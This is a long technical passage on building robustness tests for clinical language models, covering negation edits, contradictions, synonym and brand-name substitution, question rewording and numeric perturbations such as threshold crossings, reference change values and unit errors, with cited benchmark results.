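RobBERT almost eliminated scope errors. It was less successful when the negation applied to something near the finding, as in the weight loss example, where the patient has lost weight but nobody will investigate it further. Rules can be repaired one at a time. For example, adding the Dutch word "wel" (roughly "but") would have prevented 18 errors. Repairs can also cause new errors. A program that treats a hyphen as a minus sign will negate the infection in "infection-induced disease".

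The category counts are less certain than the totals because the reviewers agreed only moderately on which category an error belonged to. RobBERT's score may have been close to the best possible on this dataset, since 28 of its 194 apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key and agreement between the human annotators was only 0.90 to 0.94.

By 2023, encoders could detect negation well, at least after training on thousands of labelled examples. Using a negation is harder than detecting it, because a detector only has to classify a marked finding as negated or not, while a diagnostic model has to detect the negation in unmarked text and adjust its conclusion.

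### Making a negation edit

The first step is to choose a finding whose negation should matter. In the woman's note, the obvious choice is her chest pain. Negating it should make a new heart attack much less likely, though her earlier one would still deserve attention.

The scope of a negation also matters. "No severe chest pain" does not rule out mild pain, and "no chest pain at rest" does not rule out pain on exertion. Similarly, "no large pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" need different expected answers. Edits like these can be useful if the tester makes them on purpose. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, built a training set of X-ray captions by changing one attribute of a finding at a time: whether it exists, where it is, or how severe it is.

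The tester must then rewrite the sentence to keep it grammatical, which here includes dropping "for two hours". "62-year-old woman. Denies chest pain or shortness of breath" works, but the note no longer gives a reason for her visit. A note with a second complaint would avoid that problem. To change only one item in a list, the tester has to split the list. For example, to give a patient a fever in "Denies chest pain, fever or cough", the tester would write "Denies chest pain or cough. Reports fever."

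The last step, as with masking, is to update every other mention of the finding, along with any measurements and parts of the plan that depend on it. If the woman now has a fever in the edited note, her temperature can't stay at 37.0 °C. The tester should record that the edit also changed a number, because the model may be responding to the number alone. A negation detector can help find mentions that still have the old meaning, but it will miss some of the cases in the Dutch error table.

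A second version that expresses the same absence without a negation cue is also useful. Abbasi and colleagues pair "no cardiomegaly" with "normal heart size", since cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. For a fever, "temperature normal" could do the same. If a model handles "temperature normal" correctly but not "no fever", it probably has trouble with the negation. If it fails on both, that suggests it isn't using the information at all.

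### When only one mention changes

If the woman's note ends with "Plan: electrocardiogram for chest pain" and the tester changes the first line to "Denies chest pain" but leaves the plan unchanged, the note contradicts itself. Neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer to "Does she have chest pain?", and the model should point out the contradiction and ask which statement is true. A model asked for a diagnosis should keep heart attack on its list of possibilities until someone has checked.

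A tester who doesn't notice the second mention will expect the answer "no". The scoring then favours a model that misses the plan over one that uses the whole note. Accidental contradictions are therefore worse than random error, because they can rank the less accurate model higher.

Deliberate contradictions make a good test, provided that the expected answer is "conflicting", as in the EviDial study of interviews about depression. But a patient's condition can change, so two opposite statements in a note contradict each other only if they refer to the same point in time. Chapman and colleagues describe a patient who was put under precautions for neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) and two days later was no longer neutropenic. The original NegEx merged the two mentions and marked both as negated.

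### Adding a negation and removing one

Changing "chest pain" to "denies chest pain" adds a negation, and changing "denies shortness of breath" to "reports shortness of breath" removes one. It is tempting to treat these as the same test in two directions, but they catch different faults. Consider three models that answer whether the patient has the finding:

| Model | Negation added: before the edit | Negation added: after | Negation removed: before the edit | Negation removed: after |
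|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores cues and always answers "yes" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Always answers "no" | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Handles cues correctly | Right | Right | Right | Right |

If a tester only removes negations and scores only the edited notes, a model that ignores the word "denies" would get full marks. If the tester only adds negations, a model that always answers "no" would get full marks. Testers can avoid both problems by counting a case as passed only if the model is right before and after the edit, and by reporting results for added and removed negations separately.

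The second model in the table is plausible because nearly all mentions of pneumothorax in the Pittsburgh reports were negated. A model trained on similar text could do well by assuming that a pneumothorax is always absent, but it would miss the few patients who have one. A model that ignores negation cues would instead raise false alarms.

### What newer models do

The EviDial results on inserted denials are based on very few valid answers. In a much larger test, *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed models a chest X-ray and asked which finding was present. The three options were a finding that was present, such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the same finding with "no" in front of it, and another finding. All the models write their answers as text, like an ordinary large language model.

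On 235 questions, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers | "No X" chosen although X was present | Correct after a rule-based repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31.5% | 153 | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.2% | 153 | 95.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.9% | 105 | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 25 | 73.2% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The fault wasn't universal, since LLaVA-Med, an older medical model, never chose the negated option on these questions. But it also appeared in a much larger sample of 135,754 further questions, where MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each chose the negated option more than 62% of the time.

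Asking the models to reason step by step helped only partly. MedGemma-4B still made 122 of these reversals, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 57. The repair in the last column is a short program that checks the model's answer. If the question asks for a present finding and the model chose "No consolidation", the program changes the answer to "Consolidation".

I don't think we can learn much from the repair about how to fix a model. In this test, the negated option always names the finding that is the correct answer. A program that never looked at the X-ray could therefore score 100% by finding the option with "no" and choosing the one that names the same finding without it. Real clinical questions don't contain this hint. The hint may also explain an odd result for GPT-4o. On a matched set of 210 questions, its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 45.7% when another wrong finding replaced the negated option,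 while MedGemma-4B's rose from 30.0% to 56.7%.

Fang and colleagues also asked which finding was absent, and counted "No edema" as a contradiction when the expected answer was "Edema". Many people would accept "No edema" as a clumsy but correct answer. On one set of 507 such questions, step-by-step reasoning raised LLaVA-Med's count of contradictions from 42 to 446, but the increase reflects how it worded its answers more than whether it misjudged the X-rays. Testers of text models can avoid the problem by asking "Does the patient have edema?"

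### Do "pain" and "no pain" look alike to a model?

The usual explanation for failures with negation is that an encoder gives "pain" and "no pain" nearly the same vector. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

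Much of the evidence comes from models that match images with text. CLIP, the best known, learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on a benchmark called NegBench and found that they often gave "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector. On one set of everyday photographs, CLIP chose the right description 82% of the time when it stated what was in the picture, but 3% of the time when it stated what wasn't. Larger versions did no better. For chest X-rays, accuracy fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH when the models had to choose between "lung opacity" and "not lung opacity" instead of between "lung opacity" and another illness. Training CLIP on millions of artificial captions with negations improved its results, though the size of the gain on multiple-choice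 questions is unclear because the paper gives both 28% and 40%.

Abbasi and colleagues' MedNeg-Bench is a cleaner test because the two versions of each question are meant to say the same thing about the same X-ray, one with a negation and one without. All seven medical models did better on the version without negation. Two radiologists reviewed the pairs, but some are imperfect. For example, "aerated alveoli are seen" doesn't strictly exclude pneumonia in another part of the lung. For CLIP, the gap between versions was 15.4 percentage points. Ordinary further training reduced it to 9.8 points, and a method called NAST, which concentrates the training on the layers most involved in negation, reduced it to 2.8. NAST's training also included an extra kind of example, so the focus on those layers may not explain all of the improvement, although NAST also did better than the NegBench method in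 a separate comparison on the same data.

*Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, 2025) looked directly at the text vectors of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model. On a two-dimensional map, the vectors for statements with and without "effusion" overlapped. After the model was trained on opposed pairs of images and statements, the two groups moved apart, and the model retrieved the right X-rays for negated requests nearly 15% more often but did slightly worse on positive requests. This fits the explanation, but the study covered only one finding and 70 test images, and two-dimensional maps can distort the distances between vectors.

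Vectors can be close together and still easy to tell apart, so the explanation needs a qualification. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, but the sign of the second number separates them. A search program that compares whole vectors would treat the two as near duplicates, while a classifier could learn to use the second number and ignore the first. RobBERT's results on the Dutch records show that an encoder can make this distinction after suitable training.

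Abbasi and colleagues found further evidence that the information isn't lost. They gave CLIP's text encoder a correct caption, replaced its internal state at one point with the state from the opposite caption, and measured how much of the difference between the two captions' scores disappeared. The effect was largest in the first four layers and partly returned towards the last layers. So the encoder does represent the negation, though perhaps too weakly. However, the captions contrasted "no edema" with "severe edema", so some of the effect may come from "severe".

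Close vectors are a less convincing explanation for large language models, because these models can use each word of a note separately and don't have to compress it into a single vector before answering. The errors in CXR-ContraBench also seem to fit that explanation poorly. A model that overlooked the "no" would treat "consolidation" and "no consolidation" as the same option and choose between them roughly at random. MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead chose the negated option about twice as often as the correct one. Fang and colleagues likewise treat this preference as a separate fault from overlapping vectors, one that can occur in the same model but needs a different repair.

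## Substitution of synonyms

A synonym edit is supposed to change only the name of a finding. If the model's answer changes too, the model may be at fault, or the new term may differ in meaning from the old one. Most of the work in this kind of test goes into making sure the two terms mean the same thing.

### Where substitutes come from

One source of synonyms is a medical vocabulary, which groups names for the same thing under one concept. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, combines many such vocabularies. The program MetaMap finds medical terms in a text and matches them to UMLS concepts, and the tester can replace each term with another name for the same concept. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, also links each concept to broader and narrower ones, so a tester can see that septic shock is a kind of sepsis. RxNorm covers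 drugs sold in the United States and links brand names to their active ingredients. The names in a vocabulary are not chosen to fit a particular sentence, and no clinician would write some of them in a note.

Software can also find substitutes by giving each word a vector based on the words that tend to surround it, then suggesting the words with the nearest vectors. But "warfarin" and "heparin" both occur in sentences about preventing blood clots, so the software could replace "warfarin" with "heparin", a different drug that patients receive by injection.

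TextFooler, a well-known program of this type, accepts a substitute if its similarity score is high enough. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) reports that human readers judged 3% of TextFooler's edits to have changed the meaning. It also cites a later study of automatic edits, but gives that study's figure for altered meaning as 10% to 15% in one place and 38% in another, so the usual rate is unclear. TextFooler searches for substitutes that change a model's answer, and a word with a different meaning is more likely to do that than a true synonym. Substitutes that change the meaning will therefore be overrepresented among the model's apparent failures.

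A language model can also write the substitutes. It can use the whole sentence to work out what a term means, but it may change something else that the tester wanted to keep, or confuse names that look alike. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) uses a language model to find the brand names of generic drugs, and the prompt specifies drugs for illnesses of the nervous system. Without that restriction, the model might return a heart drug with the same name.

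### Kinds of substitute, and where sameness fails

People use "synonym" for several relations between terms, and only some of them guarantee the same meaning.

| Kind of substitute | Original | Substitute | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact synonym | heart attack | myocardial infarction | Very little |
| Abbreviation | prednisolone | PDL | The letters may have another meaning |
| Brand name | ibuprofen with paracetamol | Brustan | The brand may contain several drugs |
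| Lay wording | reduced eGFR | kidneys not great | The measurement disappears |
| Broader term | septic shock | sepsis | The severity disappears |
| Narrower term | adenoma | tubular adenoma | The edit adds a detail |

Replacing an abbreviation with its full term, or a term with its abbreviation, can introduce errors. A program that always expands "RA" the same way might turn "oxygen saturation 96% on RA", meaning room air, into "oxygen saturation 96% on rheumatoid arthritis". Shortening a term can make it ambiguous. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) lists "PDL" as a local name for prednisolone, a steroid, but a dentist would probably read it as the periodontal ligament, which holds a tooth in place.

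The same list shows why brand names need care. Brustan tablets contain 400 mg of ibuprofen and 325 mg of paracetamol. If a tester replaces "Brustan" with "ibuprofen", the note no longer mentions paracetamol, which matters if the question is whether the patient has taken too much of it. Replacing it with "ibuprofen and paracetamol" still omits the doses, which differ between the tablets and Brustan syrup. Salbutamol and albuterol are simpler to swap because they are generic names for the same drug, as are paracetamol and acetaminophen. Which name a doctor uses depends mostly on the country.

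Replacing a term with a broader one loses information, which is easy to miss because the broader term is still true of the patient. Anyone with septic shock has sepsis, but septic shock also means dangerously low blood pressure, and a doctor who reads only "sepsis" may not realise how ill the patient is. A model that predicts a lower risk after this substitution has responded correctly to the text.

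In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) left synonyms out of their tests because they considered them rare in practice and because some terms, such as "adenoma", have no exact synonym. In their tool, the language model Phi-4 extracts details of bowel polyps from colonoscopy and pathology reports, and a fixed set of rules then decides when the patient needs another colonoscopy. When they added one to five typing errors to each report, F1 scores fell only modestly.

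Zecevic and colleagues are right that "adenoma" has no synonym. An adenoma is a growth that can become cancerous, while "polyp" is broader and includes growths that don't count under the follow-up rules. Five premalignant polyps put a patient in the high-risk group, so replacing "adenoma" with "polyp" in a report could change the correct follow-up. But this one example doesn't show that the reports contain no synonyms. Zecevic and colleagues themselves criticise older programs for poorly handling variation in how clinicians word these reports.

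Their scheme for labelling the reports also treats "R0" and "en bloc" as equivalent, counting both as complete removal of a polyp. Strictly, R0 means that the edges of the removed tissue are free of disease, and en bloc means that the tissue came out in one piece. Whether two terms are equivalent can therefore depend on the question. A tester could swap these two when testing this tool, but not when asking a model whether any diseased tissue was left behind.

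### Checking a substitute in its sentence

These steps catch most of the failures above:

1. Decide what the original term means in this note, especially if it is an abbreviation.
2. Look up that concept in a vocabulary and choose another name for it, not the name of a broader or narrower concept.
3. Put the new term in the sentence and check that grammar, severity, timing, side of the body, dose and degree of certainty are unchanged.
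4. Check that the original sentence implies the edited one, and that the edited one implies the original.
5. Look for the old term elsewhere in the note and in any answer options.
6. Ask a clinician who hasn't seen the model's answers to compare the two versions, and report how many substitutes they reject.

The fourth step detects broader and narrower terms. "She has septic shock" implies "she has sepsis", but the reverse isn't true. The fifth step matters because a multiple-choice question may use the same drug name in the case and in one of the options. Replacing the name only in the case removes a word match that pointed to that option, so a drop in accuracy might have little to do with the model's knowledge of the drug.

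Alkaeed and colleagues automated the fourth step. They used GPT-4o-mini to reword each of 200 exam questions in ten ways, with half the questions from MedQA and half from DiagnosisQA. The changes included expanding or creating abbreviations, switching between clinical and lay language, and reordering sentences. They then used three natural language inference models to test whether the original and reworded questions implied each other. A rewording passed if at least two of the models gave a probability of implication of 85% or more in both directions and a low probability of contradiction.

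This left 1,776 of the 2,000 rewordings. Two language models rejected another 23, but a clinician reinstated eight, so the final set had 1,761. The clinician, who did not see the language models' results, objected to only 15 of the 1,776. That is a good result, though it rests on one person's judgment. Two of the three inference models were trained on general rather than medical text and could outvote the third.

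Another safeguard is to restrict what the rewriting program may change. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for 92 questions about lung cancer. Its lightest level of rewording allows colloquial and vague phrases, so "recommended" can become "advised", but forbids changes to medical entities, numbers or qualifiers, such as the group of patients to whom a recommendation applies. A program rejects rewordings that break these rules. The scoring criteria stay the same because the rewording should not change the correct answer.

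One of the paper's own examples fits the rule poorly. It substitutes "kidneys not great" for reduced eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. A patient might well say this, and a model should be able to handle it. But doctors use the eGFR to decide whether some drugs are safe and at what dose, and "not great" could describe a mild problem or a serious one. If the question gives the eGFR value elsewhere, the substitution loses little information. If it doesn't, a good model should ask for the number, and a scorer who expects the original answer would mark it down for asking.

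Chen and colleagues reported the effect of rewording for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its scores held up moderately well, with the largest drop on questions where the medical evidence is incomplete. There were only seven such questions, so one or two answers could account for much of the difference.

### Brand and generic drug names

The best-known test of drug-name substitution is RABBITS, which Gallifant and colleagues published in 2024. Its dataset contains 3,680 expert-verified pairs of product names and drug codes from RxNorm, according to *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024). Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, and reported that the accuracy of open and commercial models fell by 1% to 10%. Those models are now well out of date, but it is still unclear why their accuracy fell.

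Gallifant and colleagues suspected that the test questions were in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a question containing "sertraline" may answer wrongly when the same question contains "Zoloft", even if it can identify them as the same drug. *ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark in which 13 large language models predict whether two drugs interact, also uses synonyms to check for memorisation. A model's prediction should stay the same under a change of name if it has learned how the drug works, but may change if it has only learned that two names often appear together in lists of interactions. A changed prediction could also mean that the model has not learned the synonym.

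Generic names also contain clues that most brand names lack. Many drugs whose names end in "-olol" are beta blockers, and those ending in "-cillin" are penicillins. *What's in a Name?* (2026) gave models invented drug names with real endings, such as "tablecillin", and found that they often described the drug as a member of the class its ending suggested. In a multiple-choice test, larger models such as Llama-3.1-70B did this more than models with 7 billion parameters. So a model that knows little about atenolol could still guess from its name that it is a beta blocker. Replacing "atenolol" with the brand name "Tenormin" would remove that clue, and the model would have to know the drug.

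A brand name may also suggest who is writing. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted drug names in language models' advice on mental health. Among answers that mentioned sertraline under either name, 16.5% used "Zoloft" when a clinician asked and 35.3% when the patient asked. The pattern was similar for the other two drugs in this exploratory count. If models associate brand names with patients, replacing a generic name with a brand name might change their advice by making the text seem to come from a patient. It may be appropriate for a model to explain things differently to a patient, but it should recommend the same drug.

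Direct evidence that a model fails to recognize a name is harder to find. In an example from *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), GPT-5 wrongly answered no when asked whether the Orange Book, the US regulator's list of approved drugs, includes Prednisone Intensol as a brand of prednisone. The brand name contains the word "prednisone", so a failure to connect the two names is an unlikely explanation. More likely, GPT-5 lacked information about what the Orange Book lists.

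### Rewording exam questions

Alkaeed and colleagues gave their verified rewordings to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Seven were general-purpose models and nine had extra medical training. The researchers took each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the options, so repeating a question would always give the same answer, and random variation can't explain the changes in answers.

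On average, a rewording changed a model's answer 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. These averages understate the models' inconsistency, because each question had up to ten rewordings and one wrong answer can be enough to mislead a user. For 15% to 37% of questions, the model answered at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly.

A model can also get a low figure on this second measure by being consistently wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest figure on MedQA, 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

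The effect depended on the kind of rewording. Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes, and moving from clinical to lay language also changed many answers, particularly on MedQA. Expanding or creating abbreviations usually had less effect. This may be because the models handle abbreviations easily, but it may also be because some questions were never changed. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to leave a question as it was if it couldn't safely apply a rewording, and many questions may have had nothing to abbreviate. The program tried up to three times to replace identical copies, but any that remained would have passed every check without changing an answer, which would make these rewordings look safer than they are.

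Medical training didn't reliably help. Alkaeed and colleagues made 14 comparisons, each between a general model and a medical one of the same family and size. Only one showed a statistically significant difference in how often answers changed, and it favoured the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, over MedQwen2.5-7B by about five percentage points (p = 0.02). With 14 comparisons and no correction for multiple testing, one such result could easily be due to chance.

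The researchers compressed the models to save memory, which accounts for some of the instability. At full precision, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer after 3% of the rewordings on DiagnosisQA, compared with 7% when compressed. The researchers consider the effect of compression small overall, but it more than doubled the rate of changed answers for this model. A hospital that runs a compressed model on its own computers should therefore test the compressed version.

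### Another name or another disease

A tester can also replace a term with a different concept of the same type, such as one cancer with another. In most clinical notes this would change the facts and so the correct answer. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, however, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested an encoder that labels medical articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. Changing bowel cancer to bladder cancer doesn't change the type of article, so the label should stay the same whether a term is replaced with a synonym or a different concept.

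MetaMap identified the diseases, drugs, body parts and other topical terms in each article, and 30%, 50% or 100% of them were then replaced. In one example, synonym substitution changed "colorectal cancer" to "large intestine cancer", while concept substitution changed it to "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV".

F1 scores fell as more terms were replaced. At 30% synonym substitution, the effects were small and similar for all versions of the encoder. Scores fell further with new concepts than with synonyms, so the encoder was relying partly on an article's topic to predict its type. This probably worked in training because some diseases appear more often in certain kinds of study. The stilted names in UMLS may also have lowered the scores, since few articles contain a phrase like the one about the bladder.

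Ming and colleagues tried three remedies. The first replaced topical terms with labels such as "[DISORDER]" in half of the training articles, so that the encoder had to learn from the remaining words. The second, adversarial training, penalised the encoder for keeping information about an article's topic. The third combined the two. The researchers then tested each version on their hardest task, which replaced every topical term with a different concept and randomly deleted, inserted or swapped some words.

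| Training | F1 on original articles | F1 after the edits | Correct labels lost after the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masked terms | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking produced almost all of the improvement, and it didn't reduce performance on the original articles. Masking terms in every training article scored 0.661 before the edits and 0.591 after, which was worse than masking them in half the articles. Even with the best remedy, the encoder still lost about a fifth of its correct labels. The edits included random word changes, so the table can't show how much of the loss came from the new concepts alone.

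The remedy has a drawback that would be much more serious in clinical work. The version with both kinds of training missed a randomised trial in pigs that the standard version had correctly labelled as veterinary, apparently because it had learned to ignore animals. An encoder trained to ignore diseases and drugs would be of little use for diagnosis. Training on true synonyms would be a safer way to make a diagnostic model steadier, because the model would learn to treat two names for a disease alike without learning to ignore the disease itself.

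### Why an answer changes after a substitution

A changed answer has at least four possible explanations, and each needs a different comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the new term | Ask it directly whether the two terms mean the same thing | It is wrong about the terms that changed its answers |
| The model memorised the question | Repeat the test on newly written questions | Accuracy falls on the published questions but not on the new ones |
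| The model is sensitive to any rewording | Paraphrase as much of the text but leave the medical terms alone | The paraphrases change about as many answers |
| The substitute wasn't equivalent | Have clinicians answer one version each | Their answers change too |

A tester should first check that each substitute means the same as the original term, because the other comparisons mean little if the substitutes are wrong. The paraphrase baseline then distinguishes trouble with medical terms from general instability. Running both tests on new questions removes most of the effect of memorisation.

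Swapping synonyms in both directions also helps show whether a model hasn't learned a name or has memorised the questions. A model that hasn't learned the name "Tenormin" should do worse when "Tenormin" replaces "atenolol" and better when "atenolol" replaces "Tenormin". A model that has memorised the questions should do worse in both cases, because either swap changes the text it was trained on.

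The existing experiments make only some of these comparisons. The drop in RABBITS could reflect memorisation, unfamiliar brand names or the loss of clues in generic names. Alkaeed and colleagues dealt carefully with equivalence, but they used exam questions that the models may have seen, and they didn't match their rewordings for length. Their results still suggest that general sensitivity to wording plays a large part in small open models, since reframing a question can change the answer without introducing new medical terms. The lack of a consistent benefit from medical training also suggests this. However, some of the medical models scored lower than their general counterparts on the original questions too, so their training may not have taught them much vocabulary.

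## Variation of numbers

Numeric variation can change how a number is written or change its value. Writing "heart rate 80" as "heart rate eighty" shouldn't change a model's answer. Changing the rate to 120 may change it, depending on the size of the change and the question the tester asks.

### Format edits and value edits

Aarnes and Setty (2025) provide a useful list of number edits in *NumPert*, a study of fact-checking. They edited the numbers in claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, then asked language models whether each claim was true given the evidence. The claims are about general topics such as a company's revenue, so the types of edit apply to clinical notes better than the results do.

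| Category | Example from the fact-checking study | Clinical equivalent | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for digits | 12 → twelve | heart rate 80 → heart rate eighty | Format |
| Rounding | 1,025 dollars → about 1000 dollars | sodium 141 → sodium about 140 | Format and precision |
| Range | 25 percent → between 20 and 30 percent | heart rate 80 → heart rate 75 to 85 | Format and precision |
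| Random replacement | 100,000 → 423,823 | heart rate 80 → heart rate 37 | Value |
| Negative number | 4% → -4% | None for most measurements | Value |
| Masking | 100,000 → ###### | heart rate ## | The number disappears |

The first three categories also have a version in which the new number is wrong, such as replacing 25 percent with "between 30 and 40 percent". Tests on clinical notes need at least one more category, unit conversion, such as changing 37.0 °C to 98.6 °F.

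The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Writing numbers as words made little difference to whether they accepted true claims. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy changed by -2.9 to +7.6 percentage points. Rounding lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 22.0 points. Using ranges lowered it by as much as 38.8 points, although one model, o3, gained 1.9.

Rounding and ranges are riskier in a clinical note than in a claim about revenue. The NumPert program would round a heart rate of 94 to the nearest ten, giving "about 90". *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll et al., 2025) uses a severity scale based on clinical guidelines that counts 94 as high and 90 as normal. NumPert also builds ranges from 10% below to 10% above the original number. A temperature of 37.0 °C would become "between 33.3 and 40.7 °C", which covers hypothermia, a normal temperature and a high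 fever.

Aarnes and Setty also tried adding examples of edited claims to the prompt. Qwen3-32B then rejected 89.4% of the wrongly rounded claims, up from 78.2%, but accepted only 58.8% of the correctly rounded ones, down from 73.5%. The examples made the model stricter about numbers in general, but no better at distinguishing harmless differences from important ones. In another case, a model classed the gap between \$330,000 in a claim and \$300,000 in the evidence as minor without examples, but as a significant mismatch with them. Whether such a gap matters depends on the purpose, as it does for a 10% difference in a laboratory value.

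The masking results are the lowest, with no model above 26% unless the prompt contained examples. But the only permitted answers were "true" and "false", with "false" counted as correct, so a model couldn't answer that the number was missing.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor edit

The simplest way to change values by program is to move each one by the same percentage. Vijayaraj used shifts of 5 to 15 per cent. Here is what 15 per cent does to the 62-year-old woman's readings:

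| Measurement | Original | 15% lower | 15% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 80 | 68 | 92 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.0 | 31.45 | 42.55 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 119 | 161 |

Both new heart rates are unremarkable in someone with chest pain, although the DeVisE scale would put 92 just inside its "high" range. Both new temperatures are life-threatening, and so is a sodium level of 119 if untreated. A single flip rate for "15% edits" would therefore combine edits that should have very different effects, from almost none to almost total.

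Temperature has a further problem, because the size of the edit depends on the unit. Adding 5% to 37.0 °C gives 38.85 °C. Adding 5% to the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 98.6 °F, gives 103.53 °F, which is 39.7 °C. To see why, let $C$ be the temperature in Celsius and $p$ the proportion added. The Fahrenheit reading is $1.8C + 32$, so raising it by $p$ and converting back gives:

$$\frac{(1+p)(1.8C+32)-32}{1.8} = (1+p)C + 17.8p$$

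The extra $17.8p$ arises because the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales have different zero points. It amounts to 0.9 °C for a 5% edit and 2.7 °C for a 15% edit. If a dataset contained both American and European notes, the American ones would get larger edits, and a tester might conclude that the model reacts more strongly to Fahrenheit.

Changing a number by a percentage can also produce an impossible value. Raising an oxygen saturation of 98% by 5% gives 102.9%, but saturation can't exceed 100%.

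### Better rules for choosing a new value

One alternative is to move the number across a stated clinical threshold. The DeVisE scale supplies thresholds for six vital signs:

| Vital sign | Very low | Low | Normal | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 1–40 | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–200 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 1–70 | 71–89 | 90–119 | 120–139 | 140–220 |
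| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 1–40 | 41–59 | 60–79 | 80–89 | 90–140 |
| Breaths per minute | 1–8 | 9–11 | 12–20 | 21–24 | 25–50 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 1–91 | 92–95 | 96–100 | – | – |
| Temperature (°C, converted and rounded) | Below 32 | 32 to under 35 | 35 to under 38 | 38 to under 40 | 40 or more |

When a test changes a number to cross a clinical threshold, the new value should be well inside the next range, because thresholds are conventions and a patient whose heart rate rises from 90 to 91 is not meaningfully sicker. The tester should also name the source of the threshold, since other guidelines may use a different one.

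A second rule is to change the number within one range, so that the model's answer should not change. The two rules work best together. Raising a heart rate from 55 to 85 or from 85 to 115 adds 30 beats per minute, but the first change stays within the normal range and the second ends in the "very high" range. A model that raises its risk estimate equally for both is responding to the size of the change rather than to what the new heart rate means.

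For laboratory results, a third rule uses the reference change value. If a laboratory tests the same healthy person twice, the results will differ a little even though nothing has happened to them. The reference change value is the smallest percentage difference between two results that this ordinary variation is unlikely to explain:

$$\text{RCV} = \sqrt{2} \cdot z \cdot \sqrt{CV_a^2 + CV_i^2}$$

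$CV$ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. $CV_a$ is the analytical variation, or how much the results differ when the laboratory measures one sample repeatedly. $CV_i$ is how much the true level varies from day to day within one healthy person. The formula includes $\sqrt{2}$ because both results vary, and $z$ sets the confidence level. With $z = 1.96$, about 95% of pairs of results from a stable patient will differ by less than the RCV.

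Suppose a test has an analytical variation of 3% and a within-person variation of 4%. The second square root is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, and the RCV is $1.414 \times 1.96 \times 5$, or about 13.9%. If the patient's last result was 100, a new result of 110 could easily be chance, while 115 probably reflects a real change. The table compares this test with two others. The variation figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and a tester would replace them with figures from the laboratory and published studies.

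| Invented test | $CV_a$ | $CV_i$ | RCV | 5% edit | 10% edit | 15% edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very stable | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | Exceeds it | Exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Moderately stable | 3% | 4% | 13.9% | Within it | Within it | Exceeds it |
| Variable | 6% | 8% | 27.7% | Within it | Within it | Within it |

A 10% edit can be a real change in one lab test and noise in another. For sodium it is probably a real change, because the body keeps sodium within narrow limits.

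The reference change value (RCV) is used to judge whether a level has really changed between two results from the same patient, so it suits notes that contain an earlier result, such as "sodium 140 yesterday, 138 today". It is less useful when the note has only one result. It also doesn't measure whether a change matters clinically, since a change can exceed the RCV without affecting treatment, or fall within it and still cross a threshold at which doctors act.

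Whichever rule the tester uses, the edited number has to fit the rest of the note. For example, mean arterial pressure is the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic, so lowering a blood pressure reading from 120/80 to 90/60 lowers the mean from 93 to 70. If the note also states the mean, the tester has to change it too.

### Tenfold doses and wrong units

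Some value edits imitate human errors. Dropping a decimal point turns 0.5 mg into 5 mg, and adding a zero turns a warfarin dose of 5 mg into 50 mg. A unit swap keeps the number but changes the quantity. For example, "70 kg" might become "70 lb", which is about 32 kg, or micrograms might become milligrams, which makes the dose a thousand times larger.

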